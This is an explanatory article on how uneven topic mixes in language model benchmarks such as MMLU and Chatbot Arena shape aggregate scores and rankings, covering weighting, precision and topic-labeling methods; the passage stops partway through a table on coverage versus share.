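# Topic skew in language model benchmarks and its effect on measured ability

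## What a benchmark score is, and when its topics are skewed

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. A benchmark for language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of questions and tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers run a model on the items, score each response, and combine the results into a single number, the aggregate score. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by this score.

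Most general-purpose benchmarks contain items on many topics, usually in unequal amounts. A test may include hundreds of questions on law and none on cooking. Models do better on some topics than on others, so the aggregate score depends on the number of items per topic as well as on the model. Topic skew is a mismatch between the topics in a test and the topics its score should represent.

The mismatch matters because people act on scores. Developers use them to decide what to improve, and companies use them to decide which model to buy. Results on a single benchmark have sometimes affected the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and that a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end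 it.

### Correct answers and votes

The more common kind of score is accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right. The makers of the test prepare an answer key, and a program compares the model's answers with it. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 90%. Guessing at random on multiple-choice questions with four options scores about 25%, so that is the practical floor.

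Accuracy is easy to compute and reproduce, but it requires a right answer. Many ordinary requests, such as for a wedding speech or a plan for a week in Portugal, don't have one. For these, researchers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known system of this kind in *Chatbot Arena*, a free public website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one, or for "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

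Turning votes into a ranking takes a statistical model. Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each language model a rating, here written *r*, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model rated one unit above its opponent has about a 73% chance. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that best account for all the recorded votes. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so adding ten units to every model's rating would not change the predicted chances of winning, and no rating corresponds to "90% correct".

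The public leaderboard rates models on a scale like the one used in chess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best Anthropic model 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best OpenAI model 1,481. Under the chess convention, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 22-point lead implies that the Anthropic model would win about 53% of the votes that did not end in a tie. Readers can easily overestimate such a small lead when a leaderboard shows only ranks.

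The makers of an exam choose its topics when they choose its questions, whether or not they think about it. Arena gives visitors no ready-made prompts, so its topics depend on who visits and what they choose to type.

### MMLU, the many-subject exam

Most many-subject exams are modeled on MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It tests knowledge across 57 subjects, from abstract algebra and professional law to marketing and world religions. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in admissions. All the questions are multiple choice with four options. The test set has about 14,000 questions, with at least 100 per subject.

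Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that people have to study. Earlier tests of "commonsense", such as picking the most likely next event in a short scene, measured abilities that almost every child has, and models already scored close to humans on them. The largest version of GPT-3, then the leading language model, scored 43.9% on the new test. Untrained online workers scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%, based partly on what it called an educated guess.

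GPT-3's average score doesn't show how widely its accuracy varied by subject. It got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, about the same as guessing. The same model would have scored higher on an exam with more foreign policy and less chemistry.

MMLU scores are now mainly of historical interest. Stanford HAI lists the benchmark among those on which leading models meet or exceed the human baseline. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no MMLU results reported by the makers of four leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, has a reported score of 90.6%. Even on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 5 has reached 91.6%. MMLU is still a convenient example because its subject list is public and test makers in many languages have copied its design.

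### Domains, everyday and professional

A domain, or topic, is the subject area that an item belongs to, such as cooking, medicine or law. Domains have no natural boundaries, so researchers divide them in different ways. MMLU has 57 subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks whose items are all labelled using one scheme of six broad subject categories and 64 finer ones. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sort test items into the 23 job families of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

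The topics in all such schemes can be roughly divided into everyday and professional domains. Everyday domains are parts of people's own lives where they need help, such as cooking, travel, household repairs, hobbies and relationships. Professional domains are fields of paid work that usually require training, such as law, accounting or software engineering.

Some domains include both everyday and professional questions, and medicine is the clearest case. A parent may want to know whether a child's fever calls for a doctor. One MMLU item is about a man whose blood calcium falls after surgeons remove his thyroid, and the task is to name the artery whose branch the operation damaged. Both questions would be labeled "medicine", but a high score on surgical questions is weak evidence of how well a model advises worried parents. Law also includes both kinds of question, from a tenant's deposit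 to a merger agreement, and so does cooking, which people do at home and for a living.

A subject's label can also suggest coverage that the benchmark lacks. MMLU's nutrition subject, whose listed concepts are metabolism, water-soluble vitamins and diabetes, might be mistaken for coverage of food. No MMLU subject is devoted to cooking or travel.

### Why skew needs a target

The mix of a test set is the share of its items in each domain. Mixes differ a lot even among tests that people use for the same purpose. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares MMLU with the prompts that users submit to Chatbot Arena, both common measures of general ability. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU but 25.5% of the Arena prompts.

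Topic skew is the difference, domain by domain, between a benchmark's mix of topics and a target distribution, meaning the shares of domains that somebody wants the score to represent. Whether a benchmark has too much of one domain therefore depends on both the test and the target. MMLU has too much humanities if the target is the mix of topics in Arena prompts. If the target instead gives each of BenchHub's six broad categories an equal share, about 17%, then the Arena prompts have too much humanities as well.

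The same test can have too many or too few items on a topic, depending on the target it is compared with. Suppose 6% of the items in a test of work skills concern computing and mathematics. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, that job family accounts for 7.6% of US employment, so the test has too few such items relative to employment. If the target is instead equal shares for 23 job families, each should get about 4.3%, and the test has too many. Calling a benchmark "skewed" is therefore incomplete without naming a target. Critics of benchmarks often omit it, as do defenders who call a test "balanced".

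Three targets come up again and again.

**What users ask.** Each topic's share matches its share of the requests that people actually send to models, as recorded in Arena prompts or chatbot logs. This target suits someone who wants to know how well a model will handle a typical user's typical request. But any such record covers only some users. Around 90,000 people had voted on Chatbot Arena by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English, and people who visit a website to compare chatbots are unlikely to resemble everyone who uses one. Requests also depend on what people already trust a model to do. If a model is bad at tax questions, people may stop asking them, which reduces tax's share of the target even though the model needs to improve there. Frequency is also a poor measure of importance, since a rare question about drug interactions can matter more than a hundred requests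 for birthday poems.

**A target can be based on employment or pay.** Wang and colleagues build both kinds from official US statistics on the number of workers and the median salary in each occupation. Adding up the workers in a job family gives the employment target. Multiplying each occupation's workers by its median salary before adding gives the pay target, which gives more weight to well-paid fields such as management. Either one suits questions about the economy, such as how much of the country's work the available tests have examined at all. A cashier counts as much as a surgeon in the employment target but much less in the pay target. Much paid work is also physical, and a text-based test cannot measure it. Wang and colleagues keep that work in their scheme but separately estimate what share of each occupation's tasks is digital, so a test maker can restrict the target to work that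 software could do. Neither target gives any weight to unpaid activities, such as planning a family holiday or cooking dinner at home, however often people ask for help with them.

**Equal shares for every domain.** This target needs no data on users or wages, and it is good for finding weak spots because large domains can't outweigh small ones. But it requires a list of domains, and the result is only as neutral as that list. MMLU, for example, has separate subjects for anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine, but only one for accounting. Equal shares for all 57 subjects would give those five medical subjects nearly 9% of the total weight and accounting less than 2%, only because of how the test makers sorted their questions.

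None of the three targets is correct in general. The choice depends on the claim that the score is meant to support, and a narrow claim may need its own target. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* builds one for a legal chatbot from items that combine legal knowledge with reasoning and free-form writing. Problems arise when the target does not match the claim, as when a company cites a score from academic exam questions as evidence that its model is good at helping people with daily life. Often nobody has chosen a target. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a diverse set of subjects that people learn, but they did not say what share of the exam each should have. Anyone who quotes the plain average over all the questions has adopted the test's own mix as the target, probably without noticing.

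Skew also differs from missing coverage. Wang and colleagues define coverage as the percentage of categories in a scheme that have at least one question in the test. A single cooking question among ten thousand would make cooking count as covered but would barely reduce the skew.

### Faults that are not skew

A test set can go wrong in other ways, and complaints about benchmarks tend to run them together.

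A wrong answer key penalizes correct responses or rewards incorrect ones, whatever the topic. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and the model may then answer them from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six leading models showed signs of memorizing, on average, 72.5% of the MMLU questions it sampled. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as occurring when the best models score so close to one another, and so near the highest observed score, that the test can no longer distinguish them. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it studied.

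Fixing any of these problems does not change the mix of topics. A test could have a perfect answer key, secret questions and room for scores to rise, and still consist entirely of chemistry. A test whose topics match its target exactly may also be full of errors. Saturation is not always a fault. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a test is sound, scores bunched close to the maximum may just mean that models have mastered the task.

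In real data these problems interact, because leaks and errors may be more common in some topics than in others. If models have memorized more of the law questions than of the physics questions, they will look better at law than they are, and a law-heavy mix will raise their aggregate score. It is hard to work out which topics have leaked most. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a web search for the questions suggested that professional subjects and the humanities had leaked most, while a test of whether models could guess missing parts of the questions suggested science and mathematics.

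## How the mix of topics enters the score

A model's aggregate score is a weighted sum of its scores in the separate domains:

S = Σ w_d × a_d

Here a_d is the model's accuracy in domain d, and w_d is that domain's weight. The weights add up to 1. If 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items concern law, the plain average over all items gives law a weight of 0.3, even if nobody specified that weight.

For two models that take the same test, subtracting one sum from the other gives the gap between them:

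S_A − S_B = Σ w_d × (a_A,d − a_B,d)

When two models are tested with the same domain weights, the gap between their aggregate scores is the weighted sum of their gaps in each domain. If the weights differ, that difference alone can reverse the models' ranking.

Take two invented models and four domains:

| | Cooking | Travel | Medicine | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
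| Model B | 70 | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Gap (A − B) | +20 | +10 | −15 | −20 |

Their aggregate scores depend on the weights, which the first column gives in the same order as the domains:

| Weights | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 75 | 76.25 | B by 1.25 |
| 10%, 10%, 50%, 30% | 70 | 80.5 | B by 10.5 |
| 40%, 40%, 15%, 5% | 81.5 | 72.75 | A by 8.75 |

The models' answers are the same as before, but with most of the weight on cooking and travel, A leads by 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.15 × 15 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.75 points. A small shift in weight is also enough to reverse B's narrow lead under equal weights. If cooking and travel have the same weight as each other, and so do medicine and philosophy, A moves ahead once cooking and travel together have more than about 54% of the total.

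Reweighting can reverse the order of two models only if neither leads in every domain. If A led in all four, every term of the gap would be positive, and no weights could make the sum negative, since a weight can't fall below zero. If each model leads somewhere, either one can be put first by giving nearly all the weight to a domain where it leads. Those weights may be absurd, so a reversal matters in practice only if it happens under a target distribution that somebody would want.

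In the first MMLU results, Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3 with UnifiedQA, a much smaller model already trained on other sets of questions. UnifiedQA led by 4.8 points in the humanities, 6.2 in social science, 3.5 in science and mathematics, and 5.8 in the remaining subjects. Any weighting of those four groups leaves it ahead by 3.5 to 6.2 points, so only reweighting the subjects within the groups could have put GPT-3 ahead.

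### Counting items or counting subjects

Two common averages set the weights without reference to a target. A per-item average counts every item equally, so a domain's weight is its share of the items. A per-domain average counts every domain equally, so if there are 57 domains, each has a weight of 1/57.

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that a per-item average makes sense only if the items are a representative sample of the requests one cares about, and that the right sample differs between applications. In their example benchmark of 12 prompts, seven are about mathematics. The model that is best at mathematics ranks first when all prompts count equally, but the ranking changes under other weights.

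In MMLU, the two averages weight subjects very differently. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists the number of test items in each subject, 14,042 in all. Ten subjects have exactly 100 items, while professional law has 1,534 and moral scenarios, a set of questions about whether described actions are wrong, has 895. The 13 largest of the 57 subjects hold half of the items. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly smaller version, without the "miscellaneous" subject and some other items. Its 56 subjects range from 91 items (college physics) to 1,534, with a median of 173.

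The counts in *When Benchmarks are Targets* translate into these weights:

| MMLU subject | Weight in a per-item average | Weight in a per-domain average |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Moral scenarios | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Five medical subjects together | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| Professional accounting | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Abstract algebra | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The per-item average weights every question equally, so law, with 15 times as many questions as algebra, counts 15 times as much. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 did especially badly on the two largest subjects, law and moral scenarios. A model that got 30% on both and 50% on everything else would have a per-item average of 46.5% and a per-domain average of 49.3%.

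Both versions have been published under the name MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy over all the questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used public ranking of freely downloadable models run by the company Hugging Face, averaged the subject scores instead. A member of the leaderboard's staff confirmed this to a user who had trouble reproducing its numbers, in a thread opened by ykoreeda (2023), *MMLU reproducibility issue*. Xie and colleagues object to scoring over all the questions because the subjects differ so much in number of questions, though weighting subjects equally still favors fields split into many subjects, such as medicine.

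Dropping a domain sets its weight to zero, which can change the mix far more than the choice between two averages. HELM, a Stanford project that tests models under standard conditions, has published MMLU scores on two leaderboards. One uses all 57 subjects. The other uses only five, which *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) lists as abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Those five have 514 test items, under 4% of the full set, and law and moral scenarios have no weight in the score.

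*DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares both kinds of change. It uses 12 benchmarks to rank nine versions of one model, each trained with a different setup. Weighting the benchmarks equally instead of balancing the domains gave a similar ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). But a different version ranked first when the score covered only five mathematics tests and one science test, with no logic tests. The training setups traded ability in one domain for ability in another, so leaving out logic hid the fact that some of them had weakened it.

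### How votes acquire weights

The mix of topics affects ratings computed from votes in much the same way as it affects average accuracy. Bradley-Terry ratings are fitted so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Every win counts equally in this calculation, whatever the question's topic, so each domain is weighted by its share of the votes.

With only two models, a model's overall win rate is exactly the average of its win rates on each topic, weighted by the topic's share of the votes. Suppose model A wins 70% of the votes on programming prompts and 45% on everything else. If programming accounts for 30% of the votes, A wins 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45 = 52.5% overall and ranks first, but if programming accounts for 10%, A wins 47.5% and ranks second. With dozens of models, the ratings are no longer a weighted average, because the formula that converts ratings into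 chances of winning is nonlinear, but most of the evidence still comes from popular topics.

Arena weights its votes to correct for how often the site shows each pair of models, but the weights don't account for topic. Some pairs appear more often than others, so the calculation that Chiang and colleagues describe divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. On this basis, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that scores stay unbiased however often the site picks each model. In LMArena's *arena rank*, the announcement of the company's public ranking code, the basic example loads three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. The code can also adjust for the style of the answers.

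Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 of the site's votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 were only greetings such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Each of those votes counts as much as a vote on a difficult proof. The model minimax-m1 won 138 mathematics votes and lost 30, ranking first in mathematics but 19th overall because mathematics was a small part of the total.

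The mix can also shift without any change in the models. On May 12, 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into comparisons between two models. Prompts in these sessions are more often about coding and tend to be longer and harder. Arena corrected the new votes for bias toward the model on the left and toward models from the same company as the one that gave the earlier replies, but these corrections don't restore the old mix. It is debatable whether Arena should restore it, since someone who wants to know how models handle the requests of Arena's regular users might prefer the new mix.

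### Which domains decide the ranking

A domain can have a large weight and still hardly affect the ranking. In the formula for the gap, each domain's weight multiplies the difference between the models' scores in that domain, so a domain where they score the same contributes nothing.

The invented example could include a fifth domain, say spelling, in which A and B both score 99. If spelling gets half of the total weight and the original four domains share the other half equally, A's score rises from 75 to 87 and B's from 76.25 to about 87.6. B is still first, but its lead has halved. A saturated domain raises every model's score without putting any model ahead. It also reduces the weight of the domains where the models differ, so readers may think the models are more alike than they are.

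Domains that are too hard for every system also add little to the differences between overall scores. *Dual Exam* (2026) tests ten AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, on 1,088 items. On its 95 desktop software tasks, the agents score between 1.1 and 5.6 out of 100. The 4.5-point difference between the best and worst agent, multiplied by the category's share of the items, adds only 0.4 points to the gap between their overall scores. Scores on the 35 mobile app tasks run from 2.9 to 42.9, and the same calculation gives 1.3 points, so the smaller category has about three times the influence.

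The two factors together explain a reversal in the same benchmark. *Dual Exam* sorts its items into four domains, and its main score is a per-item average. Nearly half of the weight falls on physical tasks, such as planning household chores and finding routes, and a tenth on science. The paper says outright that these weights "reflect inventory counts, not domain importance". Under them GPT 5.6 Sol ranks second and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sixth. When the four domains count equally, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moves up to second and GPT 5.6 Sol drops to third. The published category scores make it possible to split up the gap:

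| Domain | Share of items | GPT 5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gap | Gap × share of items | Gap × 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 48.2% | 23.3 | 14.9 | +8.4 | +4.04 | +2.10 |
| Digital | 23.4% | 11.8 | 11.0 | +0.8 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Social | 18.4% | 13.6 | 22.7 | −9.1 | −1.67 | −2.27 |
| Scientific | 10.0% | 42.2 | 44.0 | −1.8 | −0.18 | −0.45 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | | | +2.38 | −0.42 |

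The two models differ by similar amounts on physical and social tasks, but in opposite directions, so their order depends mostly on how much weight each of those domains gets. Digital tasks barely affect the order, although they have more items than social tasks. Navigation alone contributes 3.4 points in favor of GPT 5.6 Sol under the per-item average, more than its entire lead. When the order reverses, the other model leads by only 0.42 points, and *Dual Exam* states that its rank changes do not establish a statistically significant difference.

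One measure of a domain's influence across a set of models is w_d × Cov(a_d, S). The covariance is large when models that do well in the domain also have high aggregate scores and the models' scores differ widely. The sum of these products over all domains is the variance of S, which measures how spread out the aggregate scores are. If every model gets the same score in a domain, the covariance is zero and the domain has no influence by this measure, whatever its weight.

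Some composite scores deliberately take account of this. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one in which benchmarks automatically lose weight as they saturate, while those that separate models gain weight. This helps rank models, but it gives more weight to the tasks on which current models differ, which may not be the tasks that matter most to a bank.

Reweighting also has little effect when models differ by similar amounts on every group of items. *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (2025) proposes sorting items into groups, though not by topic, and weighting the groups unequally to spread out the models' scores. On MMLU, accuracy varied across the groups in nearly the same way for each model, so the new weights made little difference. On the science and mathematics subjects, the best of seven models scored 0.76 under plain accuracy and 0.77 under the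 new score, the worst scored 0.51 under both, and the ranking of the seven did not change.

### How precise a domain score is

The items in a domain are only a sample of the questions that a test maker could have asked. Another sample of the same size and difficulty would give a somewhat different score. If the model answers a proportion p of n independent items correctly, the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

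sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a subject's score is largest when p, the probability of a correct answer, is 0.5. It is then about 5.2 percentage points for a subject with 91 items, 3.8 points for the median MMLU subject, which has 173 items, and 1.3 points for a subject with 1,534. Halving the error requires four times as many items.

A rough 95% range extends two standard errors on either side of the score. A model that scores 50% on 91 college physics questions might score from about 40% to 60% on a much longer test of the same kind, while the range for professional law is about 47% to 53%. Many apparent strengths and weaknesses in a table of 57 subject scores will therefore be noise. Comparing two models on the same questions is usually more reliable than these ranges imply, because an unusually hard set of questions tends to lower both scores.

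The aggregate is far more precise than its parts. Its standard error, for independent items, is

sqrt(Σ w_d² × p_d(1 − p_d) / n_d)

If accuracy were 50% in every subject, the standard error would be 0.42 points for MMLU's per-item average and 0.51 for the per-domain average. Equal weights therefore reduce precision only slightly there, even though some subjects have 15 times as many items as others. The loss is larger when a small domain gets a large weight. If a subject with 100 items gets half of the total weight, its chance variation alone adds a standard error of 2.5 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) found a milder version of this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose main score was once the plain average of six benchmarks. Because the weights were equal, the smallest benchmark contributed most of the noise.

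All of these figures assume that items are independent, and they often aren't. The 200 social tasks in *Dual Exam* come from 40 templates, and a model that fails one version of a template may well fail the others. On a pass-or-fail test at p = 0.5, the standard error would be 3.5 points with 200 independent items and 7.9 with 40, so a test with 200 items from 40 templates would fall somewhere in between.

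### Why a low philosophy score does not show weak philosophy

Model A scored 90 in cooking and 60 in philosophy. These scores don't show that A is better at cooking than at philosophy, because the philosophy questions may be harder. The cooking questions may be about basics such as how long to boil an egg, while the philosophy questions are about disputes studied in graduate school. With harder cooking questions and easier philosophy questions, the same model could have scored 60 and 90. Adding more questions of the same difficulty would not solve this, because it would only make each score more precise.

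Real tests differ in this way from topic to topic. MMLU has a high-school psychology subject, with questions like those on exams for advanced pupils, and a professional one, with practice questions for a licensing exam. Xie and colleagues looked at how 4,272 models did on each item. Every item in marketing and in high-school government and politics had an average accuracy above 50%, while most items in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics fell below that. Models may be worse at mathematics, the mathematics questions may be harder, or both may be true, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

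The answer format also affects how scores differ between domains. Suppose a model knows the answer to half of the questions in each of two domains and guesses at random on the rest. If one domain uses multiple choice with four options, the model scores 62.5% there. If the other requires written answers that are impossible to guess, the model scores 50%, and the 12.5-point gap is due entirely to the format.

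MMLU avoids this complication by using four options for every question, but a collection that draws on many sources usually can't. Formats may vary even within one profession. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, has six types of question, some of which its makers expected to be harder than multiple choice. The environmental law questions include all six types, while those on labor procedure are divided equally among only three. The paper acknowledges that these different proportions may explain part of the variation in scores between fields of law.

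Comparing models within a domain is much sounder, because they face the same items in the same format. B's 80 against A's 60 is evidence that B is better at this kind of philosophy question. Other models' scores can also serve as a reference for comparing one model's scores across domains. If ten comparable models averaged 95 in cooking and 50 in philosophy, then A, with 90 and 60, would be below average in cooking and above average in philosophy, the opposite of what its raw scores suggest. Item response models estimate the difficulty of items along with the ability of models, but they still need such a reference. Xie and colleagues set the average ability to zero in every domain, so their domain scores also show only how a model compares with the others.

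## How the topics in a test set are identified and documented

All the weights and domain scores described so far require items to be sorted by topic. MMLU's questions were sorted as they were collected. Many other test sets have no topic labels, and those that do rarely use the same ones, so researchers who want to compare the mix of topics across test sets have to label the items themselves. Large collections contain hundreds of thousands of items, too many to label by hand, so language models do most of the labeling. Researchers can train a classifier on a fixed list of categories, have a general-purpose model assign items to an existing list such as O*NET, or group similar items and then name the groups.

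### Training a classifier on a fixed list

BenchHub uses a trained classifier to label about 839,000 items by subject, in ten languages but mainly English and Korean. Its developers first wrote a list of 64 subjects, drawing on the Dewey Decimal system and Korean classification schemes. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to assign items to those subjects.

There were too few hand-labeled questions to cover every category, so the developers created training data by giving GPT-4o combinations of categories and having it describe an imaginary question that fit each combination. The classifier learned to predict the categories from these descriptions. It labels a real item from a description of that item and can assign several subjects. It is instructed to label the knowledge an item requires, not its surface topic, so a sum about counting apples is labeled as mathematics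 rather than food.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that the classifier's accuracy on subjects was 0.871, measured on 307 items that already had a subject label from their original benchmark. The classifier was counted as correct if that label was among those it assigned, so extra wrong labels did not lower its accuracy. In a stricter check, an annotator marked the wrong and missing labels on more than 200 items to which the classifier had assigned at least two subjects. The F1 score, which falls with either kind of error, was 0.835 for the six broad groups and 0.754 for the finer subjects. The developers chose these items because they were hard, so the labels in the whole collection are probably somewhat more accurate.

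The errors also follow a pattern. In English, the classifier assigns "daily life" and information technology too often and misses some life science and atmospheric science. When it confuses broad groups, it usually mixes up culture with the humanities or with science. This is a problem for anyone studying everyday topics, because BenchHub puts food, family and leisure under culture.

The classifier's accuracy also varies by language. On translated MMLU questions, a ten-language version found the right fine-grained subject for 80.4% of the Dutch questions but only 61.4% of the Swahili ones. An apparent difference in topics between a Dutch test and a Swahili test could therefore come from labeling errors.

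Errors of this size matter little for a benchmark's largest domain. When BenchHub's developers deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the labels, the largest subject group stayed the same in all seven benchmarks they examined. Rare topics are much more fragile. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 items are about cooking, and that a classifier recognizes 90% of them but also labels 2% of all the other items as cooking. It will find 90 real cooking items and 198 false ones, so cooking will seem to make up 2.9% of the test. In general,

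measured share = s × t + (1 − s) × f

where s is the domain's true share, t is the fraction of its items that the classifier recognizes, and f is the fraction of other items that it wrongly adds. Researchers can estimate t and f from a hand-labeled sample and solve for s, but the answer is very sensitive to f. If f were 1.5% in this example, the same measured share would imply that 1.6% of the items are about cooking. If f were 2.5%, it would imply 0.4%.

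### Matching tasks to occupations

Wang and colleagues labeled tasks with GPT-5 rather than training a classifier. They gave the model the text of a task and the whole O*NET scheme, and it returned every category that fit. They did this once for domains (the 23 job families and the occupations within them) and once for skills, such as getting information or working with computers.

Running the model on all 72,342 tasks in the 43 benchmarks would have been expensive, so the researchers sampled tasks from most of the large benchmarks. They added tasks in batches of five until new batches brought in few new categories, and labeled 10,288 tasks in all. This is a sensible way to identify which categories a benchmark covers, but it is less suitable for estimating each category's share of the whole collection, because it gives large and small benchmarks similar weight. WebShop, an online shopping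 test, has 12,251 tasks and WebVoyager, a web browsing test, has 643, but each contributed 300 to the sample.

GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and returned nothing for most of the others. In a check of 90 tasks, agreement between the model and two human annotators was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. An appendix describes a second check, of 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The annotators in this second check graded the model's labels, and people tend to accept a plausible label they might not have chosen themselves. Agreement might have been lower if they had labeled the tasks without seeing the model's labels.

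Most of the disagreements were about vague tasks. One task, building a music recommendation system, could reasonably be labeled media because of its content or computing because of the work involved. Under BenchHub's rule about apples it would count as computing, but a researcher who labeled tasks by content would get a different mix of topics from the same test set.

Many tasks belong to several domains, and Wang and colleagues found that 77.1% of tasks mapped to more than one. A topic's published share is therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule. In a set of 100 items, 60 might be only about law, 20 only about medicine, and 20 about both, such as questions on malpractice. Counting every label gives 80 for law and 40 for medicine, a total of 120. Splitting each shared item equally gives 70 and 30. If every item must have a single label, law's count can range from 60 to 80, depending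 on how the labeler assigns the shared items.

### Grouping similar prompts

Because visitors write Arena's prompts, Jung and colleagues derived their categories from the prompts. They first had GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each prompt's topic, so that prompts with the same purpose would be grouped together even if their wording or language differed. Another model turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The standard k-means algorithm then grouped nearby embeddings into k clusters.

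The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, k. Jung and colleagues tried values from 100 to 600. More clusters meant more specific topics, but also fewer votes in each, which made it harder to tell the models apart. They settled on 400 as a compromise, which gave an average of about 340 prompts per cluster. They then used GPT-5.2 to suggest how to arrange the clusters into broader categories. The suggestions were uneven, so the team added 10% of the higher-level categories by hand and moved 13% of the clusters. The final hierarchy has 53 middle-level categories and eight top-level ones.

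Clustering has no error rate comparable to BenchHub's 0.871, since there is no correct set of clusters to compare with. Researchers can instead test whether the results hold up when they make different choices. Jung and colleagues ran the procedure twice for each of six values of k. Each time, they noted which prompts fell into categories where the ranking of models was least like the overall ranking, and which fell into categories where it was most like it. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.71 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). This is fairly good support for their findings about rankings, but weaker support for any particular topic's share, because two runs could agree on which prompts fall into categories with unusual rankings and still assign different prompts to "cooking".

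K-means also puts every prompt into exactly one cluster, so a question about the tax treatment of a medical bill can't be counted under both tax and medicine. The clusters don't always correspond to topics either, because repetitive prompts sometimes formed a cluster of their own. For example, people often try to trip up chatbots by asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and this question occurs 205 times in the data with slight variations.

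### How the list of categories shapes the result

Even perfect labeling would not produce one true mix, because the categories themselves differ. BenchHub's fixed list and Jung and colleagues' clusters treat four familiar topics like this:

| Topic | BenchHub | Arena clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | "Food", under culture | "Food & Cooking", under everyday life |
| Travel | No category; "leisure" and "geography" come closest | "Travel & Local", under everyday life |
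| Medicine | "Biomedical engineering", under technology | "Health & Wellness", under everyday life, and "Medical & Clinical Analysis", under expert analysis |
| Philosophy | "Philosophy", under humanities and social science | "Philosophy & Ethics", under expert analysis |

A researcher using BenchHub's six broad groups would count clinical questions as technology and could not measure travel. The Arena scheme separates everyday health questions from clinical ones, which helps when comparing everyday and professional topics. But it came from Arena's prompts, so a topic that few visitors raise may not have a category.

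Missing categories can be added. BenchHub's developers described a made-up domain called "magic" and its subcategories in the classifier's instructions, then tested it on 102 made-up questions about topics such as spells. Without further training, the classifier put 94.1% of them in the new domain. Travel questions would probably be harder to classify because, unlike spells, they overlap with geography, food and culture.

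### Coverage and share

Once the items have labels, researchers can report coverage, which counts a category as soon as it has one item, or each category's share of the items. The two can give opposite impressions of the same test. Here is an invented test of 1,000 items, labeled with five domains that each have five subcategories:

| Domain | Items | Share | Subcategories with at least one item |
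|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 960 | 96% | 5 of 5 |
| Cooking | 10 | 1% | 1 of 5 |
| Travel | 10 | 1% | 1 of 5 |
| Medicine | 10 | 1% | 2 of 5 |
| Law | 10 | 1% | 1 of 5 |

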